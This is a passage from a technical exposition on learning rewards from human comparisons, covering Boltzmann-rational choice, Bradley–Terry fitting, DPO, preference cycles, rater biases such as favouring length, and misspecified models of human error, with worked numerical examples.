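Jeon and colleagues generalised the idea to many other kinds of feedback. In their account, an act counts as a reward-rational choice if one can specify the set of options the person was choosing from, which may never have been listed, and a "grounding" that translates each option into something the robot might do. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off corresponds to the robot stopping where it is, and doing nothing corresponds to the robot carrying on. The robot can then treat the act as a comparison between those two courses, using the same formula as for a pair of answers.

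The grounding can change what a signal means. Jeon and colleagues treat a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour she saw, rather than as a score of −1. They base this on experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations.

They also warn that when the set of options isn't listed, the modeller may get it wrong. Suppose the woman closes the chat after reading answer C. If her alternative was to ask a follow-up question, closing the chat suggests that C was good enough. If her alternative was to rephrase the question and try again, it may mean she gave up. The inferred reward depends on which set the modeller assumes. Explicit comparisons avoid this problem, since the annotator sees both options on the screen.

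### What choices can and cannot reveal

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on β(U(A) − U(B)). Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1 therefore give the same choice probabilities as utilities of 4, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5, or 102, 101 and 100 with β = 1. Comparisons can identify only the product of β and the reward r(x,y), and only up to a constant for each prompt x.

The constant is there because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer about dementia and driving would not change any predicted choice. Rawat gives a worked example about whether to keep or replace an engine. The rewards recovered by direct preference optimisation are 0.76 lower than the true ones for low-mileage engines and 0.10 higher for high-mileage engines, but all the preference probabilities are the same. The constant does not matter when a system chooses between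 answers to one prompt, but it means that r cannot be used to compare the best answer about dementia with the best birthday poem.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually treat β as a constant. If β is the same for every prompt, fixing it at 1 only sets the unit of reward. But if annotators are more reliable on some prompts than on others, fixing β distorts the inferred utility gaps between answers. If the better answer is ahead by one unit of utility on both the dementia prompt and the poem prompt, but β is 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second, annotators will pick the better answer 88.1% of the time on the first and 62.2% on the second. A developer who assumes β = 1 will infer gaps of 2 and 0.5, and will conclude that the improvement on the dementia prompt matters four times as much. Lay annotators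 may instead find medical answers hard to judge, in which case the inferred gaps will be smallest where a mistake would do the most damage.

Horter and colleagues propose varying β between comparisons. They ask a language model how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and lower β when that likelihood is high so that the comparison has less influence on the fitted reward. The information about β has to come from a source other than the choices. In their experiments, it comes from the language model's judgment and from validation examples whose better answer they already knew.

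### Strength of preference as a rate of error

Inverting the logistic function shows how the model measures the strength of a preference. If p is the probability of choosing A over B, then

β(U(A) − U(B)) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The developer infers the size of the gap from how often people pick B. A split of 73 to 27 implies a gap of about 1, 88 to 12 a gap of about 2, and 95 to 5 a gap of about 3.

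Error-free choices would therefore reveal only the ranking. If everyone always picks A over B and B over C, the right-hand side is infinite, and the fit keeps improving as the estimated gaps grow. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite estimates: for every way of dividing the options into two groups, some option in each group must have been preferred at least once to an option in the other. Training on perfectly consistent choices will still produce finite rewards, but their size will depend on when the developer stopped training and how strongly she penalised large values. A developer who replaced careless annotators with flawless ones would learn the order of the answers more accurately but lose the evidence about the gaps.

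The same rate can also have different causes. One annotator who wavers between A and B, picking A 73% of the time, produces the same rate as a group in which 73% firmly prefer A and 27% firmly prefer B. Someone who has to choose between answers she cannot rank may also reverse her choice from one day to the next. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that she will look imperfectly rational to a system that learns from her. The Boltzmann model represents all three cases as a small difference in utility.

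*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) analyses a separate problem mathematically: when choices are nearly unanimous, small errors in learning them can greatly change the model's other predictions. Suppose annotators prefer A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The model infers from these figures that people will choose A over B 67% of the time. If one training run learns 98.01% instead of 99%, its prediction falls to about 50%. If another learns 99.99%, its prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 0.96, but its formula gives 0.995).

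The instability comes from the logarithm above, which changes very quickly when p is close to 0 or 1. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that every pairwise model with a smooth, symmetric and increasing curve has the same weakness, so replacing Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise would not remove it. Comparing A and B directly would, but a reward model exists largely to score answers that nobody has compared, and for those answers the developer depends on this kind of inference.

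### Near-identical options

Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's axiom in 1960. In the usual version, a commuter is equally likely to go by car or by red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. Luce's axiom keeps the car and the red bus equally likely, and the blue bus must be as likely as the red one, so the car's probability falls from one half to one third. One would expect it to stay at one half and the two buses to share the rest.

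This objection applies especially to answers written by a language model, because almost any answer can be reworded without changing its meaning. With utilities of 2 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1, the woman picks B over A 26.9% of the time. If she is also offered a copy of A that differs by a comma, the formula lowers B's share to 15.5%. With ten versions of A on offer, B's share falls to 3.5%, although her reasons for sometimes choosing B have not changed. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a similar example, in which adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". It also warns that reward estimates built on the assumption can create incentives to generate undesirable messages.

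Bobu and colleagues tested the objection with routes across a grid. In a control condition, participants could go around an obstacle by one route on the left or an equally short route on the right, and 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left route and three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model, adjusted for the control result, predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did.

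As an alternative, Bobu and colleagues divide each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it. Two copies of A then count as one, and B keeps its 26.9%. In the experiment, this model predicted that 47.5% would go left, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%. The observed share lies between the two models' predictions, but closer to the alternative's. Only 37 people were in that condition, so the result is decent evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but cannot show that the alternative is accurate.

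The objection applies to choices among three or more options. It affects methods that learn from demonstrations, where the person implicitly chooses among all possible paths, and methods that ask annotators to pick the best of several answers. It does not apply directly to a dataset of pairs, because each comparison has no third answer to add or remove.

The Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply across pairs. If the odds of choosing A over B are 2.7 to 1, and the odds of choosing B over C are also 2.7 to 1, then the odds of choosing A over C must be about 7.4 to 1. This requirement is stricter than the stochastic transitivity conditions, which only set a minimum for the probability of choosing A over C. A developer can check whether repeated choices meet the requirement.

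## Fitting a reward to comparisons and optimising it

Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person's utilities determine how likely she is to make each choice. A developer fits a reward by working backwards from recorded choices to the scores that make them most probable, then trains a language model to give answers that score highly.

### From comparisons to scores

*Direct Preference Optimization* describes a standard procedure in which the developer starts with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to each prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer stores the prompt x, the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l as a triple. If the woman who asked about her father's driving picks A over C, the triple contains her question, A and C, but not how sure she was.

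The reward model is often a copy of the same language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x,y). Its loss on each triple is

loss = −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function and β is fixed at 1. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the annotator's actual choice. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B. If the two have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If A leads by 1 it is 0.31, and if A trails by 1 it is 1.31.

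The developer adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. A triple changes the two scores more when the model gave a higher probability to the opposite choice. That probability is 27% when A's score is 1 higher than the other answer's and 73% when it is 1 lower, so comparisons that the model already predicts well have little influence. If each answer's score could be adjusted independently, the loss would be lowest when every answer's predicted number of wins equalled its actual number. In a real reward model, all the scores depend on the same weights, so training on a comparison of two answers about dementia also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

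### Training against the scores

The developer next looks for a language model whose answer probabilities π(y|x) maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the one she started with. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the new model gives. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the new model concentrates on answers the reference rarely gave. The weight λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives two main reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

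The best probabilities are

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever total makes them sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives r = λ ln(π*/π_ref) + λ ln Z(x), and substitute the result into the objective. What remains is λ ln Z(x) − λ KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*.

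The table gives the result for answers A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Reference model gives A, B, C | λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 4 | 41.9% | 32.6% | 25.4% |
| One third each | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| One third each | 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 1 | 26.3% | 9.7% | 64.0% |
| 5%, 5%, 90% | 0.25 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

With λ = 1 and an even reference, the trained model gives each answer exactly as often as the woman would pick it from the three at β = 1. It therefore gives C 9% of the time, the rate at which she would pick C by mistake. To get a model that makes fewer mistakes than its annotators, the developer needs a smaller λ. If the reference instead gives C 90% of the time, C is still the trained model's most common answer at λ = 1.

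Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving λ. Annotators' consistency sets the scale of the scores, so it also affects how far training moves the model. If annotators pick A over B 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1, and at λ = 0.25 the model's odds of giving A rather than B rise by a factor of 55. If tired annotators pick A only 62% of the time, the gap is 0.5 and the factor is about 7.

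Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. The model generates an answer, which is given the reward r(x,y) − λ ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with high rewards more likely.

### Removing the reward model but not the ranking

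DPO avoids both Z(x) and the reinforcement learning by using the rearranged equation. The reward of an answer is λ ln(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When the developer subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, that term cancels, which leaves

loss = −ln σ(λ ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − λ ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

(The original paper writes this λ as β, but that β is not the rationality parameter.) The loss depends only on the probabilities that the two language models assign to answers, so the developer can train on the triples directly.

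The second row of the table provides a check. Training raised A from 33.3% to 66.5% and lowered B from 33.3% to 24.5%. The logarithms of those ratios are 0.69 and −0.31, and they differ by 1, which is the gap between the scores of A and B. Anyone with the models from before and after training can therefore calculate the reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. It can represent only reward functions, so DPO, like a separate reward model, cannot express a preference cycle. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe two approximations in RLHF: it replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each answer, and it relies on a reward model to generalise to new answers. In their account, DPO removes the second and keeps the first. However, the second seems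 to remain in another form, since the language model must now generalise from the compared answers to all the others.

DPO's penalty also stops holding the model near its reference when choices are unanimous. If annotators always prefer A to C, the loss keeps falling as C's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of λ. Raheja and Pochhi describe a variant, identity preference optimisation, that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one and a fixed target gap. There, an answer that wins every comparison gets a gap of 1 and one that wins 70% gets 0.4, whereas the Bradley–Terry gaps are infinite and 0.85. The variant limits how far unanimous choices can move the model, but it still fits one number to each answer.

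### What the fit recovers when no scores are right

Statisticians have proved that this kind of fitting recovers the true scores when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the triples instead, without assuming that true scores exist. For each pair of answers they take the share of comparisons that each answer wins. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if there is a positive number h(x,y) for each answer such that

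(times y beats z) / (times z beats y) = h(x,y) / h(x,z)

for every pair that annotators compared. The scores are then the logarithms of h.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, so the odds of each win are 7 to 3. If each output had a score h, and the odds of one beating another were the ratio of their scores, the three odds would multiply to 1, because each score would appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product is actually about 12.7, so no scores can produce these odds.

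The condition covers only pairs that annotators compared. If nobody compares A with C, there is no loop, and scores with two gaps of 0.85 fit the data exactly. In a dataset with only two answers per prompt, the comparisons for a single prompt can never contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because a loop needs at least three answers.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe the condition in terms of how the data arise. If, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources, the Bradley–Terry model always fits. The score of an answer is then the logarithm of how much more often the first source produces it than the second. For example, suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong model as preferred and every answer from a weak model as rejected:

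| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model writes | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Weak model writes | 20% | 30% | 50% |

In the resulting dataset, A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, B beats C with odds of 5 to 1, and A beats C with odds of 15 to 1. These odds multiply (3 × 5 = 15) as the Bradley–Terry model requires, even though nobody compared any answers. A perfect fit is therefore poor evidence that someone with a settled ranking produced the data. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not fit when a developer creates the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then not independent.

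When no scores fit, minimising the loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus an average KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares for each pair. The average gives each pair a weight proportional to how often annotators compared it. The "closest" model therefore depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare, as the 70% cycle shows:

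| A–C comparisons for each A–B comparison | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | 65.2% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 42.0% |
| True shares | 70% | 30% |

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted scores are equal. The average loss is then 0.693, the same as if the annotators had chosen at random. If A and C are never compared, the fit predicts that annotators will prefer A to C 84.5% of the time, but they actually do so 30% of the time.

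These differences carry over into training, even though the same people hold the same preferences in both cases. With equal scores, the language model stays at its reference for any λ. Without the A–C comparisons, a model trained from an even reference at λ = 0.25 gives A 96.6% of the time, although people would choose C over A in 70% of direct comparisons.

More data of the same kind does not remove the error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated choices that no scores could reproduce, along with choices that followed the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 triples, the fitted scores were close to the expected ones in both cases. But the predicted choice probabilities were wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average for the choices that no scores could reproduce, and by 2.8 for the Bradley–Terry choices.

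### Margin and connectivity

Even when true scores exist, a finite dataset may not identify them. Pukdee and colleagues prove a bound on the error that depends on two properties of the data.

The margin is the gap between the true scores of two answers. If the margin between A and B is 1, an error of less than 1 in estimating it still leaves them in the right order, but if the margin is 0.1, a much smaller error can reverse them.

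Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the answers on which the developer will use the reward model. For any two candidate reward functions, one divides their average squared disagreement about the compared pairs by the variance of their difference over those answers. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. If annotators compare only A with B, two reward functions can agree on that pair but give C different scores, so connectivity is zero and the data cannot determine C's score. Adding comparisons of B with C links all three answers. Spreading the same total number of comparisons over all three pairs doubles the connectivity.

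To test this on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and evaluated all the models on prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, one of the four.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
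| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |

The two datasets at the bottom consist largely of comparisons about safety, and have large margins but low connectivity to the general-purpose test questions. This fits the theory, but four datasets are too few to establish much, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test data was similar to its own. Another reward model had also relabelled the test pairs using a single score for each answer, so the test could not reveal preferences that no ranking fits.

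### Small changes near certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli showed that when annotators have compared A and B only with C, the predicted preference between A and B is unstable if the preferences involving C are nearly certain. The implied odds of A beating B are the odds of A beating C multiplied by the odds of C beating B. If C beats both answers 99% of the time, the implied chance that A beats B is 50%. The table shows how this chance changes when either 99% figure changes slightly.

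| C beats A | A beats B, if C beats B 99% of the time | A beats B, if C beats B 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83.9% | 72.1% |
| 98% | 66.9% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 33.1% |
| 99.5% | 33.2% | 19.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

The implied probability changes about 25 times as fast as the chance of C beating A when both figures are 99%, and at the same rate when both are 50%.

If C is much better than both A and B, their order hardly matters, because the trained model will nearly always give C. The more worrying case is when C is plainly bad and both A and B beat it 99 times out of 100. Suppose one more annotator picks C over A by mistake, so that A wins only 98 times. That single mistake lowers the implied chance that A beats B from 50% to 33%. At λ = 0.25, a language model whose reference model gave A and B equally often would then give B 94% of the time.

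To check whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples, the second beat the third in a share that they varied from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and no example compared the first with the third. The models' preferences swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training data. However, some swings fell outside the range the formula predicts, which they suggest may be due to the model's existing biases or difficulties in optimisation. The experiment therefore confirms that the trained preferences are unstable, but is weaker evidence that this formula explains the instability.

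They describe a trade-off in which a developer either accepts this sensitivity or weakens strong preferences in the data. They also propose asking annotators to rank three or more answers at once, and prove that this shrinks the sensitive region. But the proof concerns the probabilities of whole rankings, so it is unclear how much the change would help with predictions about two answers.

### The same loss without a reward

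Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, interpret fitting the reward differently, as density estimation, the statistical task of recovering a distribution from data. They suppose that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p*, which gives every answer a probability, and that she picks A over B with probability p*(A)/(p*(A) + p*(B)). This is Luce's rule with probabilities in place of strengths. They prove that the loss is lowest when exp(r) is proportional to p*, so the fitted reward is the logarithm of p* plus a constant.

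They illustrate this with a simulated annotator whose distribution over the numbers from −10 to 10 has two humps. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers at random, simulated the annotator's choices and fitted a small neural network to those choices. The exponential of the network's reward, scaled to sum to 1, closely matched both humps.

On this reading, a developer does not need to maximise a reward. They can set r equal to ln π, and the language model that minimises the loss is then p*. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, p* gives the same percentages as the KL-penalised optimum with λ = 1 and an even reference, but they mean something different. If rewards measure quality, C's 9% is an error rate, and lowering λ to 0.25, which raises A's share to 98%, is an improvement. If p* is the target, C should appear 9% of the time, and the same change makes the model misrepresent the annotator.

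Comparisons cannot show which of the two readings is correct, because both assign the same probability to every choice. Which one is more plausible depends on the prompt. If the woman asks for a birthday poem, her varied picks may well mean that she likes variety. If she picks an answer that leaves out something her family must report, it is hard to believe that she wants that answer 9% of the time.

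Dumoulin and colleagues regard the correct model of annotators' choices as essentially an empirical question. They also report that wrong assumptions about annotators can produce badly adapted language models, particularly when annotators have diverse viewpoints. The changed interpretation therefore still needs Luce's rule, since a 70% cycle matches no p* either.

### Comparison-trained rewards in current practice

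Some rewards do not depend on comparisons. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a paper from the developer Skywork AI, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe growing interest in rule-based rewards, which check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. They argue that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences, for which they still fit a reward to comparisons. For example, a rule-based reward could check whether an answer about dementia cites the right reporting rule, but not whether the answer is kind.

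Rubrics lie somewhere in between. A developer writes down what a good answer should do, and a language model judges whether each answer does it. Liu and colleagues describe rubric-based reward models as much more robust than ordinary ones that output only a score. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, a 72-billion-parameter rubric model scored 82.1 on average, and their own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on comparisons, scored 84.1. The rubric model did better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6) and on questions with several equally good answers (90.1 against 81.2). Fitting scores to forced choices may separate answers that deserve to tie, which could explain the second difference, but the two models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

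Liu and colleagues trained eight reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss alone, on 26 million comparisons selected from a public collection of 40 million. They write, however, that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context, and they call their model a "smooth surrogate" for noisy, partly intransitive preferences. They expect cycles mainly among near ties, in subjective tasks and where groups of annotators disagree. They kept the Bradley–Terry model because it is simple and makes their results comparable with those of other open reward models.

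They deal with inconsistency by changing the data:

1. Language models label each comparison by task, objectivity and how controversial it is. About three quarters of the comparisons count as objective, and about as many as having low controversy.
2. Human annotators check a small set, with the help of search engines and language models. They discard pairs when they cannot tell which answer is better.
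3. Over eight rounds, Liu and colleagues fit a reward model, find the human-checked pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about, and add similar pairs with new labels.
4. For the tens of millions of remaining pairs, they use reward models and language-model judges to decide which to keep. One filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with a reward model trained on human-checked data and with at least one other judge.

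The selection appears to improve the results. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the starting model, while adding filtered ones produced steady gains. But the filter in the last step removes comparisons that contradict a model that gives each answer a single score. Some of those comparisons are mistakes, and others may be accurate reports of preferences that no ranking fits. After such filtering, a good fit is only weak evidence that the original choices came from one ranking. Liu and colleagues support their claim that the filtering resolves conflicts by reporting how often the new labels agree with human-checked ones, but this rate doesn't measure how many cycles remain.

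Their best model was an experimental version that also learned from discarded pairs with the labels reversed. It agreed with 79.8% of users' choices in a benchmark of about 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. The remaining fifth may include careless clicks and disagreements between users as well as the reward model's own errors.

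## When human errors are systematic

Many human errors are systematic, but the Boltzmann-rational model treats a person's mistakes as random, an assumption under which they should cancel out as a developer collects more choices. If readers tend to mistake length for quality, their errors will favor longer outputs, and further comparisons will only make the developer more confident in the wrong score.

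### More comparisons do not remove a bias

Suppose a developer takes answer A, about dementia and driving, and writes a padded copy that has the same facts and is neither better nor worse. If raters chose at random between the two, the fitted reward gap would approach zero. If they instead pick the longer one 65% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with β fixed at 1 assigns the extra length a reward of ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. The table shows the range that would contain the fitted gap 95% of the time.

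| Comparisons | Raters choose at random | Raters pick the longer answer 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 0.21 to 1.03 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 to 0.04 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.004 to 0.004 | 0.615 to 0.623 |

Adding more raters does not help if they all share the same bias, and training amplifies that bias. At λ = 0.25, a language model that initially gave both versions equally often ends up giving the padded one 92% of the time.

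A bias can also reverse a real preference. If the unpadded answer were better by 0.5, unbiased raters would choose it 62% of the time. Raters whose bias again shifts the log-odds by 0.62 would choose it only 47% of the time, so the developer would conclude that padding improves the answer.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate errors from preferences

The example assumes that the two answers are equally good, but a developer who sees only the choices might reasonably conclude that people like long answers. The log-odds of 0.62 are the sum of the value raters place on length and the bias it causes. Raters could value length at 0.62 and have no bias, or value it at 0 and have a bias of 0.62. They could also dislike length, at −0.38, and have a bias of 1. All three explanations predict that raters choose the longer answer 65% of the time.

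Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because one can pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Watching her in more situations does not help, since the proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

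The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves its predictions unchanged. The woman who picks A 66.5% of the time when A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1 would do the same if the rewards were −2, −1 and 0 and β were −1. In the second case, A is the worst answer for her, yet she picks it most often. Developers rule this out by assuming that β is positive, but they cannot confirm that assumption from her choices.

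One might hope to rule out such explanations because they are contrived. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour, including the true ones, contain enough information to compute that behaviour.
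2. A few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into a degenerate explanation. One says that she wants nothing and simply acts this way. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, so that she never makes a mistake. These explanations are therefore about as short as any that fit.
3. The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

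Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from its opposite. The first two steps depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is one character long. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments.

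People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result therefore shows only that preferences can't be learned without assumptions. Assuming that people choose better answers more often than worse ones is enough to determine the sign of β, but working out how much of the 0.62 is bias requires some independent information about length.

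That information might come from how a person reached her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and think her opponent's hand is weak, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is strong. These goals are opposites, but an observer could tell which one she has from her reasoning. The observer would still need to know which parts of that reasoning represent the cards and which represent the opponent.

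### What a wrong model of choice costs

Every method must assume something about how people err, so in practice it matters how much harm a wrong assumption does. Several studies between 2021 and 2024 examined this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. Most of the experiments used simulated people, because measuring the error in the inferred reward requires knowing the true one.

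In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) built eight kinds of imperfect decision-maker by altering parts of the standard calculation for planning ahead. Some overestimated their control over chance events, some were too optimistic, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Chan and colleagues placed them in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and calculated the probability an ideal observer would give to the true reward out of 64 candidates.

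When the observer knew the bias, seven of the eight kinds of biased person revealed more about their reward than a perfectly rational person did, at least at the most favourable strength of the bias. This is possible because biased behaviour can vary more with what a person wants. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer did hardly better than guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed. Watching them was about as informative as narrowing the four possible rewards down to two.

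The benefit disappeared when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, and the inferences could then be worse than keeping the initial probabilities. For instance, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she has not noticed a larger one further away. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice counts as evidence that the larger reward is not much better. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. This suggests that a rough model of the error can be useful, although the test environments were very simple and the observer was choosing from a short list of rewards.

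*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, a model of a person can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer recorded, which is unlikely to occur naturally. More optimistically, the paper also proves an upper limit on the average squared error in the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model. This limit requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as the reward for something rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again.

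They tested this in three grid environments and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. For one test they recorded ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The result is encouraging, but the unknown reward in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A modelling error can distort a reward model for chat answers in far more ways.

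Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, objected to how Hong and colleagues measured error. Two reward functions can assign nearly equal values and still rank everything in opposite orders, for example if one gives A 0.001 and B 0, while the other gives A 0 and B 0.001. Skalse and Abate instead used a scale from 0, where two reward functions give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving, to 1, where their rankings are exact opposites.

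On this scale, no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a small error if the observed behaviour is even slightly off. In the example with A and B, under the Boltzmann model at β = 1, one person picks A 50.02% of the time and the other 49.98%, so a tiny disturbance makes them indistinguishable although their preferences are opposite. Confusing them would do little harm because neither cares much, but the scale ignores the stakes, which makes it a demanding standard.

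Another of their results concerns the discount rate, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step she has to wait. If the observer assumes a slightly wrong rate, the error can reach at least 0.5, however small the mistake. Suppose the observer assumes a rate of 0.98 and the person's true rate is 0.99. A reward function that adds 980 for entering a place and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later looks harmless to the observer, because 1,000 × 0.98 is 980. For the person, it amounts to a loss of 10, which could outweigh everything else she cares about. The observer could avoid such cases by excluding strange reward functions in advance, but would have to be sure that the true one was not among them.

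By contrast, a wrong β does no harm on this scale if it is positive and the same everywhere, because it only changes the unit of reward. The discounting result also matters less for a rater comparing two finished answers than for someone acting over time. When raters compare answers, the main danger is a bias that acts directly on their choice, as in the length example.

### Comparing by reward or by regret

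A choice model can also be wrong about what people compare. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judging two short clips of behaviour compare the total reward in each, called partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead compare regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

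Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches its goal, and people compare a clip of it taking two steps towards the goal with a clip of it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the older model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that people will usually prefer the first clip, as most readers probably would. A developer who assumes partial return would have to explain that preference by giving the two clips different rewards, even though every step has the same true reward.

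Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described people's choices better than partial return did and led to better learned rewards. This does not show that people calculate regret. A later paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), notes that a third model, based on the change in expected return over a clip, also fitted the choices better than partial return.

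For chat assistants, the distinction often makes no difference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that the two models agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end, and each action has a fixed result. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions, because adding a word always changes the text in the same way. The models could still disagree about part of a conversation, where a clarifying question may be valuable for what it makes possible later.

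### Letting β vary

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by writing known biases into the model of behaviour or by learning that model from data, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. A less ambitious fix keeps the Boltzmann formula but lets β vary. Horter and colleagues review methods that set β from evidence other than the choices, such as the rater's expertise, the type of feedback, or the rater's response time.

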